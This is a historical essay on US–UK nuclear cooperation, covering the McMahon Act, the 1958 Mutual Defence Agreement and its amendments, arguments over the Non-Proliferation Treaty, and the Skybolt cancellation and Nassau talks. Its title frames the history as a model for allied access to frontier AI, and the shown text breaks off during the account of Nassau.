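# US–UK nuclear supply, from the 1958 agreement to Trident, as a model for allied access to frontier AI

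## Why did Britain turn to the United States after building its own bomb?

The United Kingdom has had nuclear weapons since 1952, and for most of that time it has relied on the United States for part of what it needs to keep them, on terms no other US ally has had. The legal foundation is the Mutual Defence Agreement, a treaty signed on 3 July 1958, under which the two governments exchange nuclear weapon information, materials and parts. A second treaty, the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, let Britain buy American submarine-launched missiles, first Polaris and later its successor, Trident.

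A submarine nuclear force has four parts. The warhead is the nuclear explosive, and the missile carries it to the target. The submarine hides the missiles at sea and launches them. Command consists of the people, codes and radio links that a government uses to decide on a launch and send the order to the crew. Britain today builds its own submarines and assembles its own warheads, but it draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy, and the prime minister decides whether to fire them.

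Arguments about whether a nuclear force is "independent" often confuse two kinds of independence. Operational independence is the ability to decide on and carry out a launch without another state's consent or help. Procurement independence is the ability to build, maintain and replace the system without another state's help. A country can have the first without the second. For example, an air force with imported fighters can send them into battle tomorrow but may have trouble flying them in five years if the maker stops supplying spares. In 1945 British ministers did not expect to have to choose between the two, because they regarded the bomb as a joint discovery and assumed their wartime partnership would continue.

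### The wartime promises and the McMahon Act

That partnership rested on the Quebec Agreement, which Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed in August 1943. It merged the British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, with the American Manhattan Project, created a Combined Policy Committee to manage the joint work, and barred either country from using the bomb against a third without the other's consent. Britain gave that consent in July 1945, when its representative in Washington agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, the two leaders had agreed a further paper that extended military and commercial co-operation beyond the end of the war.

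Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the Hyde Park paper did not bind his successors. When the British raised it that June, the Americans could not find their copy. Andrew Brown, in a chapter for Harvard's Belfer Center, attributes the lapse of the Quebec terms to domestic and international complications that came with peace and crowded out the bilateral relationship. In November 1945 Harry Truman, the new president, signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers promising "full and effective co-operation", which the Americans read as covering only basic science.

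Congress then barred the exchange by statute. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, included among its stated purposes a programme to control scientific and technical information. The Act made passing "restricted data" on nuclear weapons to foreigners a crime, with death as the maximum penalty, and made no exception for Britain, which had helped to produce the data. While Congress was debating the bill, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, was arrested for spying for the Soviet Union, which did not help Britain's case. The Act overrode the presidential promise on which Britain had relied, and every later attempt to restore the exchange had to get past Congress as well.

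Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. Ministers feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe again, as it had after 1918, and that Britain would no longer be a leading power without the bomb. They kept asking for American help. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted on the use of the bomb, and released uranium ore the Americans needed, in return for a limited exchange of technical information.

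In 1949 the two governments came closer to the bargain most relevant to a comparison with AI, access in exchange for restraint. In the one direct offer of this kind, Washington proposed to make American-built bombs available to Britain if Britain curtailed its own programme. Most of the bombs would have stayed in North America, with only those the war plans required stored in Britain. Britain would have had nuclear weapons well before its own target date of late 1952. It refused, saying that a first-class power could not "depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance", and proposed instead to limit its programme, without ending it, in return for American bombs. Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission and several senators opposed that version. Washington did not trust Britain with the weapons, and the arrest of another British-based spy, Klaus Fuchs, in February 1950 put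 an end to the proposal.

### A bomb, then a bigger bomb

Britain exploded its first atomic device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, after spending about £100 million. The yield was about 25 kilotons, equivalent to 25,000 tons of TNT. Less than a month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion reaction. It yielded 10.4 megatons, about four hundred times as much as the British device, so Britain now needed a far more powerful weapon to keep up.

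Britain's bomb did little to change American policy at first. A policy paper in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, a collection published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, kept the design and manufacture of atomic weapons among the things no foreign government should be told, unless officials later found an exception to be in the national interest. The powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the nuclear programme, saw little for the United States to gain from sharing with a country several years behind.

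Dwight Eisenhower, president from January 1953, disagreed. He thought the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and got it loosened in stages. On signing the first revision, Eisenhower (1954) said in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that allies could now have data for training and for judging an enemy's atomic capabilities. Weapon design remained off limits because the new act still barred any communication that would reveal important information about the nuclear components. When the administration agreed in June 1956 to give Britain submarine reactor technology, the Joint Committee disputed its right to do so. In a letter to Eisenhower, the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson (1956), attributed the dispute to "honest differences of opinion" over what the 1954 act meant. Eisenhower, with an election coming, withdrew the offer. Relations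 then reached a low point during the Suez crisis that autumn, when Washington forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt.

Britain meanwhile was trying to build a hydrogen bomb by itself, in a series of tests in the central Pacific called Grapple. The first three tests fell short of the one-megaton goal, and the largest explosion came from a big fission bomb rather than a hydrogen device.

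| Date | Test | Approximate yield | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1952 | Hurricane | 25 kilotons | First British fission bomb |
| 15 May 1957 | Grapple 1 | 0.3 megatons | Hydrogen device, well below its design yield |
| 31 May 1957 | Grapple 2 | 0.7 megatons | Large fission bomb |
| 19 June 1957 | Grapple 3 | 0.2 megatons | Hydrogen device, well below its design yield |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X | 1.8 megatons | First successful British hydrogen bomb |
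| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y | 3 megatons | Improved hydrogen bomb |

Britain still wanted American help after its successful test in November. Turning a device that worked on a Pacific island into a weapon that an aircraft or missile could carry required further work, and Britain lacked the resources to develop a range of such weapons. British planners wanted the weights, dimensions and firing sequences of American bombs so that British bombers could carry them. They also wanted American warheads for Blue Streak, the ballistic missile Britain was developing. This help promised to save millions of pounds, and it would spare the government the embarrassment of further tests if the powers agreed to a moratorium, which by then looked likely.

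### Sputnik and the change of law

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This gave Americans who had taken their technical lead for granted evidence that they were behind, at least in rocketry. Six days later Harold Macmillan, who had become prime minister after Suez, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their resources, and he flew to Washington later that month. He was also worried about a fire at the Windscale plutonium works on 10 October, which had put British nuclear competence in question, and he had spare copies of the report on it destroyed.

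Eisenhower declared the two countries interdependent and promised to ask Congress to amend the McMahon Act. A joint group under Strauss, who by now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Sir Edwin Plowden, head of the British atomic authority, took up the exchange of nuclear information. Strauss had helped block the 1949 deal, but his growing regard for Plowden did much to change his mind. Eisenhower told Congress that friendly countries were wasting talent and money on problems their friends had already solved.

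The administration asked for discretion to co-operate with all the NATO allies, but Congress would not go so far. *Public Law 85-479* (1958), which Eisenhower signed on 2 July, allowed the president to share restricted weapon data only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The same condition applied to transfers of non-nuclear weapon parts and of nuclear material for use in weapons. Weapon data and nuclear material also had to be necessary to improve the ally's own ability to design, develop or make weapons. The president had to find that the exchange would promote American security without unreasonable risk, and the ally had to be making a substantial contribution to the common defence.

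Congress had in effect applied the condition only to help with making nuclear weapons, not to help with using or carrying them. An ally with no weapons programme could still receive submarine reactors and their fuel, data for training and war planning, and information for making its delivery systems compatible with American weapons.

The statute leaves "substantial progress" undefined. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), the Senate debate established that only Britain would qualify for the time being, but critics objected that a later administration might interpret the term loosely. The Federation had feared that the original draft would spread nuclear weapons to more countries, though it was content to treat Britain as a special case. Anderson shared this fear. His amendment extended the condition to non-nuclear parts,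 because otherwise an ally might assemble what he called a do-it-yourself bomb kit. Congress could also block any agreement by a resolution of both houses within sixty days of its submission, or thirty in that year's session.

The rule made sense as a barrier to proliferation, since it kept American designs from creating new nuclear states. But because an ally had to build a bomb first, the United States could not lawfully offer design help as a reward for not building one. The condition remains in force in *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code, and it is a problem for any attempt to use the British case as a precedent for rewarding allies that do not develop a technology.

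Building a bomb did not guarantee help either, because the law says only that the president "may" authorise it. France exploded its first device in February 1960. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Franco-American talks that followed proceeded under the sections of the law on training and readiness, but not the one on weapon design. At a U.S. Congress hearing in 1961, the resulting agreement was described as similar to those with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, none of which had a bomb.

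### Which mattered more, Sputnik or the hydrogen bomb?

Historians have not fully settled what restored the exchange, but Sputnik fits the dates best. Eisenhower promised to seek the change of law in late October 1957, when Britain had completed only the disappointing first round of its Grapple tests. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in the *London Review of Books* in 1992 that the British government had bluffed that year, letting the world believe it had a hydrogen bomb. If they are right, Britain did not yet have one when Eisenhower made his promise. His own views do not explain the timing either, since he had wanted to share more since 1953. Congress had stood in the way, and Sputnik shook it.

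Eisenhower used Sputnik to argue for sharing with every ally, so Sputnik cannot explain why Congress allowed it only for Britain. Britain's hydrogen bomb is offered as the explanation for that exception. *The Long Wait* (1987), Timothy Botti's history of the negotiations, credits both with helping to overcome the old distrust. He argues that British security lapses mattered less once the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead and Britain had built the weapon by its own efforts. *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001), by Lorna Arnold and Katherine Pyne, describes how American scientists met their British counterparts in August 1958 and found designs worth having. The Atomic Energy Commission afterwards told the Joint Committee that some British advances would benefit the United States, which the committee had doubted a few years before.

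Most plausibly, Sputnik determined when the law changed, and the British weapons programme determined who benefited. It is harder to say how much the hydrogen bomb in particular mattered. The statute refers to "atomic weapons", which Britain had been making since 1952, so a fission arsenal might have met its wording, though it is less clear that one would have won enough votes in Congress.

Later experience gives some support to the view that American cooperation depended on British capability. Nonpro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* reproduces a 1987 memorandum advising the British defence secretary that the flow of information still depended heavily on how credible the Americans judged Britain to be. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had largely stopped testing, the United States withdrew its support from everything except basic technology, even though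 the treaty remained in force and the Cold War continued.

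## What does the 1958 agreement allow, and is it compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The 1958 agreement mainly permits cooperation, by exempting Britain from the American ban on sharing nuclear weapon data. In 2004 the British government told Parliament, in a memorandum reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004), that without the agreement the United States "cannot share nuclear technology or transfer materials to the UK". The agreement does not oblige either side to supply fixed amounts of anything, so the United States could cut back its help in the 1960s without breaking it. The US Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country.

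### What each side may send

As signed, the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations, 1959) has twelve articles. Article I applies two tests from the American statute to both countries. Each must contribute substantially to a common defence, in practice through NATO, and the sending government must judge that the transfer serves its own security without unreasonable risk. An American administration that came to distrust Britain could therefore refuse a particular transfer on its own judgement, without giving notice or breaching the agreement. The preamble states that both countries have already made the "substantial progress" that Congress required of an ally.

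Article II sets different tests for sharing two kinds of information. The two governments decide jointly what information is necessary for defence planning, training, assessing an enemy's weapons, making delivery systems fit their warheads, and military reactors. If the information would help the other side design and make weapons, the government holding it decides what is necessary, after consulting the other. For example, if a British aircraft were to carry an American bomb, the two governments would settle together which of the bomb's dimensions Britain needed. If scientists at Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, wanted to know how the same bomb worked inside, American officials would have to consult Britain but could decide on their own that it didn't need to know.

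Article III let an American company sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant, along with enriched uranium fuel for ten years and the information needed to build and run more such plants. Westinghouse supplied the plant for HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear-powered submarine. Rolls-Royce drew on it for the British reactors that followed. Britain had to indemnify the United States against any accident after the plant left American soil.

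The 1958 text did not cover weapon parts or materials for weapons. The two governments added them a year later in Article III bis, set out in the UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1959). Under this article, the United States may send non-nuclear parts, such as casings or firing circuits, that are specially designed for weapons and contain no plutonium or enriched uranium. It may also send nuclear material for British weapons if it judges that Britain's weapons work needs it. Britain may send the United States nuclear material and equipment for military purposes. The quantities, times and terms of these transfers are "as may be agreed".

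| Article | What may pass | Who decides | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| II, paragraph A | Information for planning, training, assessing enemies, delivery systems and military reactors | Both governments jointly | Either side can give a year's notice |
| II, paragraph B | Information for designing and making weapons | The government giving it, after consultation | Either side can give a year's notice |
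| III | Naval reactors, their fuel and related information | The supplier sets acceptable terms | Only if both agree |
| III bis | Non-nuclear weapon parts and nuclear materials | Both agree quantities and terms; the United States judges the need for weapon materials | Until 2024, on a fixed expiry date; since then, only if both agree |

Article V bars either side from transferring complete weapons. The agreement's definition of an "atomic weapon" excludes the means of carrying it if that is a separable part, so a missile without its warhead does not count as one. Britain bought its missiles under the Polaris Sales Agreement rather than the 1958 agreement.

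Several articles restrict what the recipient can do with what it gets. It may use the information, parts and materials only for defence plans in the mutual interests of the two countries, though the agreement doesn't specify who decides what those interests are. If the recipient's scientists make an invention using shared information, the recipient must give the other government the patent rights in that government's country, but keeps a free licence for its own government's use. Article VII, which matters more for British policy, bars either side from passing what it has received to a third country unless the original owner authorises it or has already given that country the same thing. Britain is free to co-operate with France on nuclear weapons, but after more than six decades of exchange it would have to work out which of its knowledge was its own and which came from the United States.

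### How the exchange works in practice

Scientists and engineers do most of the work under the agreement in joint working groups (JOWOGs). Each group covers a technical subject, such as warhead physics, high explosives, nuclear materials, electrical components or the response to a weapon accident. Members visit one another's laboratories and compare results, and senior officials hold periodic "stocktake" meetings to review the whole programme.

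The exchange was detailed from the beginning. According to Dombey's *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* (2026), the minutes of the scientists' first meeting in 1958 show that the Americans disclosed the size, weight, shape, yield and nuclear material content of several weapons. Dombey suspects that the United States declassified the minutes by mistake.

Britain and the United States bartered nuclear materials. Britain's reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross produced plutonium, but enriching uranium was expensive for a country of its size, and the United States had much larger enrichment plants. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that raises the yield of a fission explosion. Half of it decays in a little over twelve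 years, so warheads that use it need a continuing supply.

The barter benefited both countries but left Britain more dependent on the United States. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the early 1960s because it could get the material more cheaply by trade. But it later built its own tritium plant at Chapelcross, which began production around 1980. A country can undo this kind of dependence if it is willing to pay for the production facilities it had earlier avoided building.

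Testing was harder to do in Britain, so the British used the American test site in Nevada, where they carried out 24 of their 45 nuclear tests between March 1962 and November 1991. All 24 were underground. The British team brought a device from Aldermaston, and the Americans provided the shaft, the range and much of the support. No British tests took place there between September 1965 and May 1974, roughly the period when American support shrank.

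In October 1992 a new law passed by Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing. John Major's government wanted to go ahead with further tests it had planned, but it had nowhere outside the United States to hold them, so the law ended British testing too. The 1958 agreement gave Britain no say in the decision. Later joint work in Nevada has included two experiments, in 2002 and 2006, that used conventional explosives to compress plutonium without setting off a chain reaction.

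Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) reports that the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group critical of nuclear weapons, counted 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons sent from the United States to Britain in 2020–2023. The count does not distinguish complicated assemblies from small components, so it is better evidence that the supply is routine than of how much of a warhead is American.

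Joe Pitt-Rashid, a director in the Ministry of Defence's nuclear organisation, accepted before a House of Lords committee in October 2024 that more goods and materials flow into Britain than out of it under the agreement, and that on balance the United States subsidises Britain's nuclear capability (International Agreements Committee, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). He could not put a figure on the saving, because it consists of things Britain never had to do. He said Britain's main contribution is expertise, since very few people in the world are qualified to check this sort of work and each country's scientists can challenge the other's.

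### The renewals and the 2024 amendment

Articles II and III bis had different time limits from the start. Article III bis allowed transfers only before 31 December 1969 unless the two governments extended it. Hansard (1995), the record of British parliamentary debates, lists six amendments that took effect between 1969 and 1994, each mainly to extend the article. From the 1980s the extensions ran for ten years. The 2004 amendment did little more than move the end date from 2004 to 2014. The 2014 amendment moved it to 2024 and let the United States supply any number of submarine reactor plants, rather than the one originally allowed.

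Each renewal also required the president to find again that the exchange was in the American interest. In 2004 George W. Bush told Congress that helping Britain keep its nuclear forces credible was in the American interest, because Britain intended to maintain viable forces and had committed them to NATO.

In July 2024 the two governments agreed to remove the expiry date. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" wherever they occur in Article III bis. The change took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Transfers of parts and materials, which would have stopped if either government had let the date pass without an extension, can now continue unless someone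 decides to stop them. Britain had just begun a long programme to replace its warheads and submarines, and it no longer faced a deadline that could fall under an unfriendly president.

The same amendment also allows Britain to transfer reactor technology to the United States, not just receive it, although Pitt-Rashid said there was no current plan to do so. It replaces Britain's earlier promise of indemnity with a waiver under which the recipient of a reactor gives up most claims against the supplier. It also commits the two governments to settle any disagreement through talks, "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms". If the United States withheld something Britain believed it was due, Britain could not take the dispute to a tribunal under the agreement.

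The change ended the renewals that had brought the agreement before Parliament every ten years. Lord Goldsmith pointed out in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024) that Parliament had not debated the amendments of 1994, 2004 or 2014. His committee asked the government to report on the agreement every ten years instead. Pitt-Rashid had described some of the amendments as housekeeping, but agreed to stop using the word after Lord Boateng questioned him.

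### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XII, the agreement stays in force until both governments agree to end it, except for Article II, which covers the exchange of information. Either side can end Article II on one year's notice, but the original wording allowed this only on certain dates. The 1959 amendment set the earliest at 31 December 1969, with later dates every five years.

It is unclear whether those dates still apply. The consolidated text in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2014) mentions one year's notice but no dates. However, the amendments of 2004, 2014 and 2024 did not change the sentence on termination, and Kuramitsu (2024), in *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, quotes the Nuclear Information Service as saying that either state can leave "at certain times". Unless an amendment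 between 1969 and 1994 removed the dates, the next opportunity to leave is 31 December 2029, and a government that wanted to leave then would have to give notice by the end of 2028.

Lord Verdirame, an international lawyer who sits in the Lords, said in the same debate that an expiry date had always looked out of place, because ending this kind of co-operation would in any case require agreement and several stages. This is a correct reading of Article XII, but the United States can stop supplying Britain without terminating the agreement. It can find under Article I that a transfer is too risky, decline to agree quantities under Article III bis, or decide under Article II that Britain does not need a piece of design information. Congress can also restrict co-operation by changing the law, because Article V requires each side to co-operate in accordance with its own legislation. Notice protects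 Britain against a formal end to the exchange of information, but hardly at all against a slow reduction like the one it experienced in the 1960s.

Britain would still have obligations if the agreement ended. Under the text in force since 2024, the limits on use, the security rules and the ban on passing things to third countries would continue to apply to anything already transferred. Dombey wants Britain to leave its nuclear relationship with the United States and work with France, and suggests that Aldermaston could build warheads to a French design. Britain could do so, but it would need American permission to show French scientists anything that came from the United States.

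### What Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, ten years after the Mutual Defence Agreement, and came into force in March 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and everyone else. Britain and the United States are in the first group. West Germany, whose signature many governments thought essential, joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

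Baroness Chalker, a Foreign Office minister, read Article I of the treaty into the parliamentary record in Hansard (1993). In it, the nuclear-weapon states make two promises. The first is not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", whether "directly, or indirectly". The second is not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Much of the argument about the Mutual Defence Agreement comes from reading these promises as one. The first covers weapons supplied to any recipient, while the second covers assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so whether the agreement is compatible with the treaty depends on what the United States is supplying.

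**A complete weapon.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from giving a finished bomb or warhead to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes Britain despite its status as a nuclear-weapon state. Handing over American-built bombs, as Washington offered to do in 1949, would now breach the treaty. The Mutual Defence Agreement also bans such transfers, and the British government relies mainly on that ban to defend the agreement. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* states that the agreement does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons, other explosive devices or control over them, and is therefore consistent with Britain's obligations.

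A separate dispute concerns American bombs that allied aircraft would carry in a war. Britain's plan to buy F-35A aircraft for that role is unlawful, according to legal advice in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Britain's Nuclear Expansion Breaches Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* (2025). Those bombs do not come to Britain under the 1958 agreement.

**Designs, parts and materials.** The promise not to assist in Article I covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, only those states promise not to seek or receive help in making weapons (treaty text in International Peace Institute, 2010). Dombey concludes that nuclear-weapon states remain free to help one another, and that the Mutual Defence Agreement and the Polaris agreement are unaffected. He is right about Article I. He credits Britain and the United States with drafting the treaty, but the decisive text came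 from identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union put forward in August 1967. If anything, this helps his case, because the Soviet Union knew that the Americans were helping Britain and accepted wording that did not stop them.

Opponents have argued that the ban on transfers covers this help. In 2004 a motion by the Labour MP Llew Smith quoted the words "any recipient whatsoever" and argued that the renewal undermined Article I. He could cite a committee of the treaty's 1995 review conference, which noted differing interpretations of what nuclear-weapon states owe one another and suggested that some dealings might have violated the article's "spirit and objective". A 2024 motion signed by 27 MPs went further, alleging that both Article I and Article VI had been violated (UK Parliament, 2024).

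Part of this argument is serious. The treaty forbids indirect transfers as well as direct ones, and a supplier could try to evade the ban by sending a weapon in pieces, the "do-it-yourself kit" that Senator Anderson worried about in 1958. If the United States sent Britain every component, including a finished nuclear core, and left it only the final assembly, that would be hard to distinguish from transferring a weapon. The exchange as the agreement describes it stops short of this. The parts it covers are non-nuclear, the nuclear material is transferred as material rather than as finished cores, and Britain makes the core and assembles the warhead. Showing a breach of Article I would therefore require evidence of what has actually been transferred, and neither motion offered any.

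**Missiles without warheads.** This is the clearest of the three cases. Article I does not mention missiles. When allies asked about them during the negotiations, the United States replied that the treaty would ban the transfer of bombs and warheads but would not cover delivery vehicles, whoever received them. On that reading, the sales of Polaris and later Trident were lawful because a missile is not a nuclear explosive device. Article I, read this way, would have allowed the sales even if Britain had been a non-nuclear-weapon state, as long as they included no warheads.

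### Does renewal break the promise to disarm?

The stronger legal objection relies on Article VI, under which every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and nuclear disarmament. Before the 2004 renewal, the barristers Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin advised three disarmament groups that it was "strongly arguable" that renewing the agreement would put Britain in breach (*Mutual Defence Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2004). They wrote that renewal pointed to the "continuation and indeed enhancement of the nuclear programme" (quoted in CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement*, 2024). On this argument, a state that has promised to work towards giving up its weapons cannot in good faith sign a treaty whose stated purpose includes improving its ability to design and make them.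 In a second opinion, *The Maintenance and Possible Replacement of the Trident Nuclear Missile System* (2005), they applied similar reasoning to the replacement of Trident, which they called a material breach.

The argument that the agreement conflicts with Article VI of the treaty has some authority behind it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Article VI requires states to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. At the treaty's 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The removal of the expiry date in 2024 also strengthens the argument, because an indefinite arrangement is harder to describe as a stopgap until disarmament.

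Pitt-Rashid, speaking for the government, told the Lords committee that the agreement is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is a weak defence, because eight amendments have taken effect since the treaty came into force. His stronger argument was that Britain remains committed to negotiating in good faith, but when Lord German asked what Britain had done about this in the previous ten years, he could not say and offered to write to the committee. Lord Verdirame, who had been Britain's counsel when the Marshall Islands sued it over Article VI at the International Court of Justice, agreed with the government that there was no breach. Britain won that case in 2016, on the president's casting vote after the judges split eight to eight, because the court found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed it. The court therefore did not rule on what Article VI requires.

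The wording of the treaty supports the government's position. Article VI requires states to negotiate, but it does not forbid a nuclear-weapon state to maintain or improve its weapons in the meantime, and the states that wanted such a prohibition in 1968 did not get one. Renewal can be evidence that a government is not negotiating in good faith, but a court would also want to look at the rest of its conduct. "Strongly arguable" is a fair description of that position, and a more cautious claim than the MPs' "violates".

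The Article VI argument also has little to do with sharing. If improving an arsenal breaks the promise to disarm, France breaks it by developing warheads on its own, and Britain would still break it even if it used only British parts.

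## What was agreed at Nassau, and what did the "supreme national interests" clause mean?

The 1958 agreement helped Britain make warheads but did not provide a way to deliver them. Britain relied on the Royal Air Force's V-bombers, which British planners expected Soviet air defences to make obsolete by the late 1960s. Between 1960 and 1962, Britain cancelled its own missile, lost the American missile it had chosen instead, and obtained a better American one at a conference in the Bahamas.

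### From Blue Streak to Skybolt

Britain began developing Blue Streak, a land-based ballistic missile, in the mid-1950s. It burned liquid fuel, and by 1958 officials feared that a Soviet attack would destroy the missiles on the ground. Britain is small and crowded, so the missiles would also have had to stand near towns. In February 1960, after spending about £60 million by Harold Macmillan's reckoning, ministers decided to cancel Blue Streak, provided they could get a replacement from the United States.

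The replacement for Blue Streak was Skybolt, a ballistic missile that a bomber would launch from more than 1,000 kilometres away, beyond the reach of Soviet defences. It would keep the V-bombers useful into the early 1970s. In March 1960, Dwight Eisenhower agreed to sell Skybolt at the production cost of each missile, while the United States paid for all the development, and Macmillan let American submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. The British government announced the end of Blue Streak in April.

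These were generous terms, but they held only as long as the United States wanted Skybolt for itself. A panel of Eisenhower's science advisers had doubts about the missile as early as May 1960, because Minuteman, a new land-based missile, could do the same work for much less money. In December it recommended cancelling Skybolt. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under the new president, John F. Kennedy, at first defended Skybolt before the Senate. Then in October 1961 the US Air Force raised its estimate of the development cost by more than $100 million, to $493 million, and of the production cost by $591 million, to $1.27 billion. By November 1962 McNamara wanted to cancel Skybolt.

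The US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to cancelling Skybolt. In a memorandum of 20 November, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, they told McNamara that 100 extra Minutemen would not make up for the 1,012 Skybolts they had planned. They also warned of political trouble, since Britain had rejected Blue Streak to join the programme. The American commander in Europe was counting on 72 British bombers armed with Skybolt. A Vulcan V-bomber could carry two, so Britain needed perhaps 150 missiles, far too few to sustain the programme without American orders.

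### What each government misread

In April 1961 the Kennedy administration decided that it would prefer Britain to give up nuclear weapons eventually. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, written in 1962, quotes the directive as saying that it would be desirable "if the British decided to phase out of the nuclear deterrent business". The United States was not to prolong the life of the British force, except by continuing Skybolt if American needs alone justified it. Dean Rusk wanted no commitment to help Britain acquire Polaris, and feared that a larger British force would make it harder to resist pressure for a German one. In a speech in June 1962, McNamara said that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous, expensive and not credible.

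When Washington moved to cancel Skybolt, many in Britain suspected a plot. The Spectator's *Danger* (1962) repeated an American technical journal's hint that a wish to end the British deterrent lay behind the decision. Kennedy had heard that British staff at the Douglas Aircraft plant building the missile thought its troubles were political.

Eisenhower's advisers had wanted to cancel Skybolt before Kennedy took office, and the early date of these technical doubts is evidence against a plot. McNamara told the British that Skybolt was the most complex system the Americans had attempted and that only 20 to 30 per cent of the missiles were likely to work. He also admitted that the United States would have considered going ahead if it had had no alternatives. The policy of 1961 influenced what followed the cancellation more than the technical doubts did, because it made officials reluctant to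 offer Britain a lasting replacement.

The quarrel puzzled Kennedy enough that in March 1963 he asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised him, to investigate it. Neustadt's *Report to JFK* (1999), which stayed classified for thirty years, traced the crisis to a misunderstanding between the two governments. Macmillan had based his defence plans on the assumption that Washington would finish Skybolt and sell it to Britain.

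The documents support Neustadt's account. Macmillan thought he had a gentlemen's understanding with Eisenhower that went beyond the terms of the contract. He attributed rumours that Skybolt was failing to rival firms and services. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) records that McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suspected that Britain might never have bought Skybolt anyway. Rusk was more worried about the British position, and leaned towards a major effort to help with the remaining development costs. Kennedy was not eager to pay a large share for a weapon that only Britain would use.

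McNamara went to London the next day with three alternatives. Britain could finish Skybolt at its own expense, take an adapted version of another air-launched missile, Hound Dog, or join a multilateral force. He kept a fourth option in reserve. He could offer something more modern, such as Polaris, on condition that the British force would join a multilateral one if the allies ever created one.

### The bargaining at Nassau

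Kennedy and Macmillan met in Nassau from 18 to 21 December 1962. Kennedy immediately improved the offer on Skybolt by proposing that the United States pay half the remaining development cost. Britain would get the missile for about $100 million, and the Americans had already spent several times that amount on it.

Macmillan turned down Skybolt because public American criticism had damaged its reputation, and a deterrent has to impress the other side. His defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, gave a more practical reason, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). He said such systems succeeded only if the developer worked at full speed and could expect a large order at the end. The US Air Force had dropped out, so the only order would be Britain's. Hound Dog was also unsuitable, because it would leave a British bomber eighteen inches of clearance at take-off and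 would not be ready until bombers were nearly obsolete.

Polaris was the remaining option, and Macmillan argued that switching to it from Skybolt was merely changing a lame horse for one that could run. Kennedy replied that these were two different races. Skybolt would have prolonged the life of a bomber force that was becoming obsolete, whereas Polaris would give Britain a new force for decades. He also expected the French, and later the Germans, to ask for the same.

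The two sides also meant different things by a joint force. Macmillan wanted each country to contribute its own ships and aircraft under its own government's control. George Ball, the US under secretary of state, wanted mixed-nationality crews and no right to withdraw. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, said that fifteen fingers on the trigger would never work.

Macmillan knew he was in a weak position. He blamed himself for Britain's situation, telling Kennedy that he should have gone on developing the British missile. His remaining threat was that Britain would make its own submarines and missiles, which would mean higher taxes, cuts elsewhere in defence and a deep rift with the United States. He could also warn that his successors might want to abandon nuclear weapons altogether, and ask whether they would make better allies. He offered to put the whole British Polaris force into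 the common pool if the British government could take it back in an emergency like that of 1940.

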